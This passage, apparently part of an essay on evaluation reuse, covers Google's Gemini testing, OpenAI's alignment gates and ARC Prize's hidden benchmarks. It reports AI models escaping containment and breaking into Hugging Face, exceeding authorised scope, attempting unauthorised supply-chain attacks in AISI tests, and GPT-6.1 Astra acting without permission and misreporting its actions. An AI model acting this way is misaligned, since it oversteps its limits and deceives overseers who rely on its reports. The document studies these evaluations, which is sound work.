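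The outside groups that test Google's models choose their own methods, and Google considers their findings when it decides whether a model has reached a critical level. With Gemini 2.5, these groups also gave Google their prompts and the model's answers, and Google passed findings on to its modelling teams. A group that shares its prompts this way can't be sure that the developers of the next Gemini haven't seen them. It can write new prompts each time or hold some back.

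### How many versions a laboratory tests

Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists 16 Gemini cards dated between January and early November 2026. The 16 models wouldn't all face the same tests, since some are audio or image models. Even if they did, 16 steps would be a modest budget. The accuracy-floor example would need about 2,400 labels under hidden release and 4,100 under full release, so hiding the results would save only about 1,700 labels.

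But a laboratory may test many candidates for each model it releases. Google can run capability evaluations after a training run and on "various candidates of a model version", according to the framework report on Gemini 3 Pro. Ten candidates for each of the 16 cards would make 160 steps. Hidden release would then need about 2,900 labels and full release 24,000. The number of candidates therefore matters more to a test owner than the number of releases, but neither of the two model cards gives the number of candidates.

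### OpenAI's blocking test

OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to go through a "blocking alignment evaluation process" before staff could use it internally. The term implies a gate that should keep a failing model out of internal use. Staff waiting for a model can see whether they get it, so they learn at least the outcome of the gate. If the developers are among them, fully hidden release is impossible, even if OpenAI withholds the detailed results.

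In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. In response, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when facing a difficult or impossible task. According to OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

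After the incident, OpenAI had paused certain frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and strengthened its alignment training. The incident thus changed both the training and the tests. If the new training included situations much like those in the evaluation, the 0% shows that Astra learned to handle them, but it is weaker evidence about different situations. The number of cases also matters, because with 100 independent cases and no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

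A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, gave a less favourable result. AISI simulated situations in which a model could carry out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or services they depend on. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra was more likely to do so than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The two results are compatible, because a model can stay within its limits in one kind of situation and exceed them in another. AISI could find this difference because it was not using OpenAI's test, which shows why a laboratory should not rely only on a test modelled on its last incident.

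### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had shelved the release after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", mainly in staying within its scope and authorisation and in how it told users about the work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

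During testing, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued with a project without asking for permission. It also gave inaccurate accounts of its actions. OpenAI described it as more deceptive than its predecessor. Jain told the *Journal* that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The *Journal* did not name the evaluations.

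The public therefore knows the areas in which the model fell short but not the scores, pass marks or sample sizes, which would help in judging the decision. A new model exactly as safe as the old one will still do worse on about half of a set of noisy tests. Two lower results among 40 small tests would mean little, but two large drops on the most important tests would mean a lot. Jain's description of the model's behaviour suggests that OpenAI had more evidence than two chance declines.

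The developers presumably know at least as much as the public, so they would have learned far more than a single fail result, including a possible cause. OpenAI had reduced what it calls "model laziness", the tendency to put in less effort when a task gets difficult. Mint describes a trade-off between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions. A developer who knows this can look for training that rewards finishing a task even when the model should have stopped to ask.

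The three news reports don't state how OpenAI intended to use the failed results. It could have trained the same model further, corrected the source of the problem or returned to an earlier version. A later model's pass means less if OpenAI trained it directly against the two failed evaluations than if OpenAI removed the cause and kept those tests out of training. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* later presented GPT-6.2 Astra as OpenAI's new frontier model, but the model's existence alone doesn't show which of these options OpenAI chose.

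OpenAI gave up a planned release because of its own tests, when its training staff and safety staff worked for the same company. The decision is still useful evidence that a test owner in that position can refuse to approve a model. The GPT-6.1 case doesn't show whether the owner can also keep the details of the results from the developers, because it provides no evidence that OpenAI tried.

### Published scores on hidden tasks

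The ARC Prize Foundation runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which test whether AI systems can solve unfamiliar puzzles. It publishes some tasks for anyone to practise on and divides the rest into a semi-private and a private set. These two sets differ mainly in who handles the tasks during a test.

ARC Prize tests commercial models on its semi-private set. It has to send the tasks to the provider's servers, so each test exposes them to the provider. Providers must agree not to retain the data, but ARC Prize still expects some leakage over time. A provider that kept the tasks would not have the answers, but people could probably work them out, because the benchmarks are made up of puzzles that humans can solve. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) acknowledges this risk for the 120 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the benchmark.

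The private set is for the ARC Prize competition, and very few people have access to it. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* explains that entrants submit programs, which run on Kaggle without internet access. Because the programs run on the host's side, entrants never receive the hidden tasks. During the competition, entrants see intermediate scores on the semi-private tasks, and the private tasks determine the final ranking. This follows Kaggle's usual division into public and private scores.

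The host publishes the scores of commercial models. The deadline is 30 days after the test if the model is already public, or 30 days after its public release if it is not. Sponsors cannot delay publication. The policy does not specify whether a laboratory learns an unreleased model's score before the public does.

The foundation tells providers that its tests are not a development tool and that they should not expect to optimise repeatedly against its feedback. It chooses which models to test, which limits how often a laboratory can adapt to a score, but the policy sets no maximum number of tests per laboratory. The 30 days also begin at public release, so they never begin for a private variant that stays unreleased. If a laboratory could test several variants, see the scores and release only the best, it would have the same advantage that private testing gave some companies on Chatbot Arena.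 Nothing in the policy indicates that this has happened.

The small number of tasks makes luck more important. If a model can solve half of all such tasks, its score on a random 120 would have a standard error of about 4.6 points. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. It often tests a model at several reasoning levels, which gives the model several chances at a lucky result. It promises to explain why when it omits a level, for example because of repeated timeouts, and this makes it harder to publish only the lucky levels.

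The foundation releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year, rather than retiring a set after a particular result. This schedule is easier to plan for than first-change release, since the host knows when it will need the next set. But the schedule doesn't depend on how much developers have learned, so the host would replace the set on the same date after a year with three tests or 300.

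### Comparing a public score with a hidden one

ARC Prize looks for overfitting by comparing scores on public and semi-private tasks. Developers can train on the public tasks, so their models tend to score higher on them. If the gap narrows over time, the semi-private tasks may have leaked.

The gap can also narrow without a leak, because two scores must move closer together as both approach 100%. In ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, a leak would widen the gap instead. Its public tasks are harder than its semi-private ones, so the semi-private score is normally higher already, and a leak would raise it further.

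When outside developers submit their own open-source systems, ARC Prize accepts a new score only if the public and semi-private results differ by no more than 10 points for ARC-AGI-1, three for ARC-AGI-2 and 15 for ARC-AGI-3. Thresholdout uses a similar comparison between training and holdout accuracy.

The older leaderboard post gives an idea of what this check can detect:

| System | Public score | Semi-private score | Difference |
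|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt's system | 42% | 43% | −1 |
| icecuber, a 2020 competition winner | 39% | 17% | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 | 21% | 14% | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% | 3.5 |

Under the current 10-point limit for ARC-AGI-1, icecuber would fail the check and the others would pass. Icecuber's public score was nearly as high as Greenblatt's, but its semi-private score was less than half as high. Readers can't tell from the table how much of icecuber's drop came from overfitting, because the public tasks in this version are also easier than the semi-private ones.

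The three-point limit for ARC-AGI-2 is very strict for a set of 120 tasks. Suppose a system has not overfitted and can solve half of all public and semi-private tasks. If the tasks behave like independent draws, its semi-private score will differ from 50% by more than three points about half the time, and variation in the public score makes agreement even less likely. The check would therefore reject many sound systems along with overfitted ones. A developer could respond by making small changes until the two scores happened to agree, and a pass would then be weaker evidence against overfitting. How easy this would be depends largely on what a developer learns after a rejection, which the policy does not state.

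### Approvals of medical software

A regulator has to tell the maker of a medical device whether it may sell an update. If the regulator judged successive updates on the same patient data, the company would learn whether each one passed and could use that result in developing the next, as under full release. The regulator could still withhold the scores and the patient records.

Feng and colleagues, most of whom worked at the FDA, simulated this set-up. A regulator could reduce what a company can exploit by replacing the patient data after each approval, as under first-change release, but fresh patient data are scarce. Feng and colleagues proposed recycling the error allowance, which keeps the data in use but makes the threshold more complicated.

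### What became of ease.ml/ci

In 2020, Karlas and colleagues presented a successor to ease.ml/ci at KDD, a data mining conference. They believed it was the first such system to work smoothly with existing development tools. Microsoft's research site lists the paper, but the abstract describes a design and an implementation without reporting any users, so it is not evidence that companies adopted the system.

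The replay of eight emotion classifiers shows that the calculations can work on real models. It does not show whether a team would keep supplying thousands of new labels or accept a month without results. Ce Zhang, one of the designers, no longer has a research group at ETH Zurich, where the work was based.

The idea of a gate has become common, but the public rules of the organisations above do not include the accounting behind ease.ml/ci. The two Gemini cards and ARC Prize's testing policy set neither a step budget nor a failure probability, so outsiders cannot calculate how much a test can be reused before its results become unreliable. The organisations rely instead on protections such as separate test teams, contracts, new prompts and regular replacement of the tasks. Some of these address problems that the formulas leave out, such as leaks and models fitted to one kind of task.

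### The practices side by side

| Practice | What the developer learns | When | Who else sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, manual red teaming | General findings; access to prompts not stated in the two cards | Not stated | The public, as a brief summary |
| Google, child-safety thresholds | Not stated in the two cards | Not stated | The public learns that the released model passed |
| Google, outside safety tests of Gemini 2.5 | Findings, passed on by Google | After the tests | Google also received the prompts and answers |
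| OpenAI, blocking alignment test | Presumably at least whether staff may use the model | Before internal use | Staff waiting for the model |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Presumably at least the areas in which it fell short | Before the planned October release | The public, through the press and without scores |
| ARC Prize, commercial models | Score on semi-private tasks | Within 30 days of release or testing; earlier access not stated | Everyone |
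| ARC Prize, competition | Semi-private scores during the contest; private tasks decide the ranking | During and after the contest | Everyone who follows the leaderboards |
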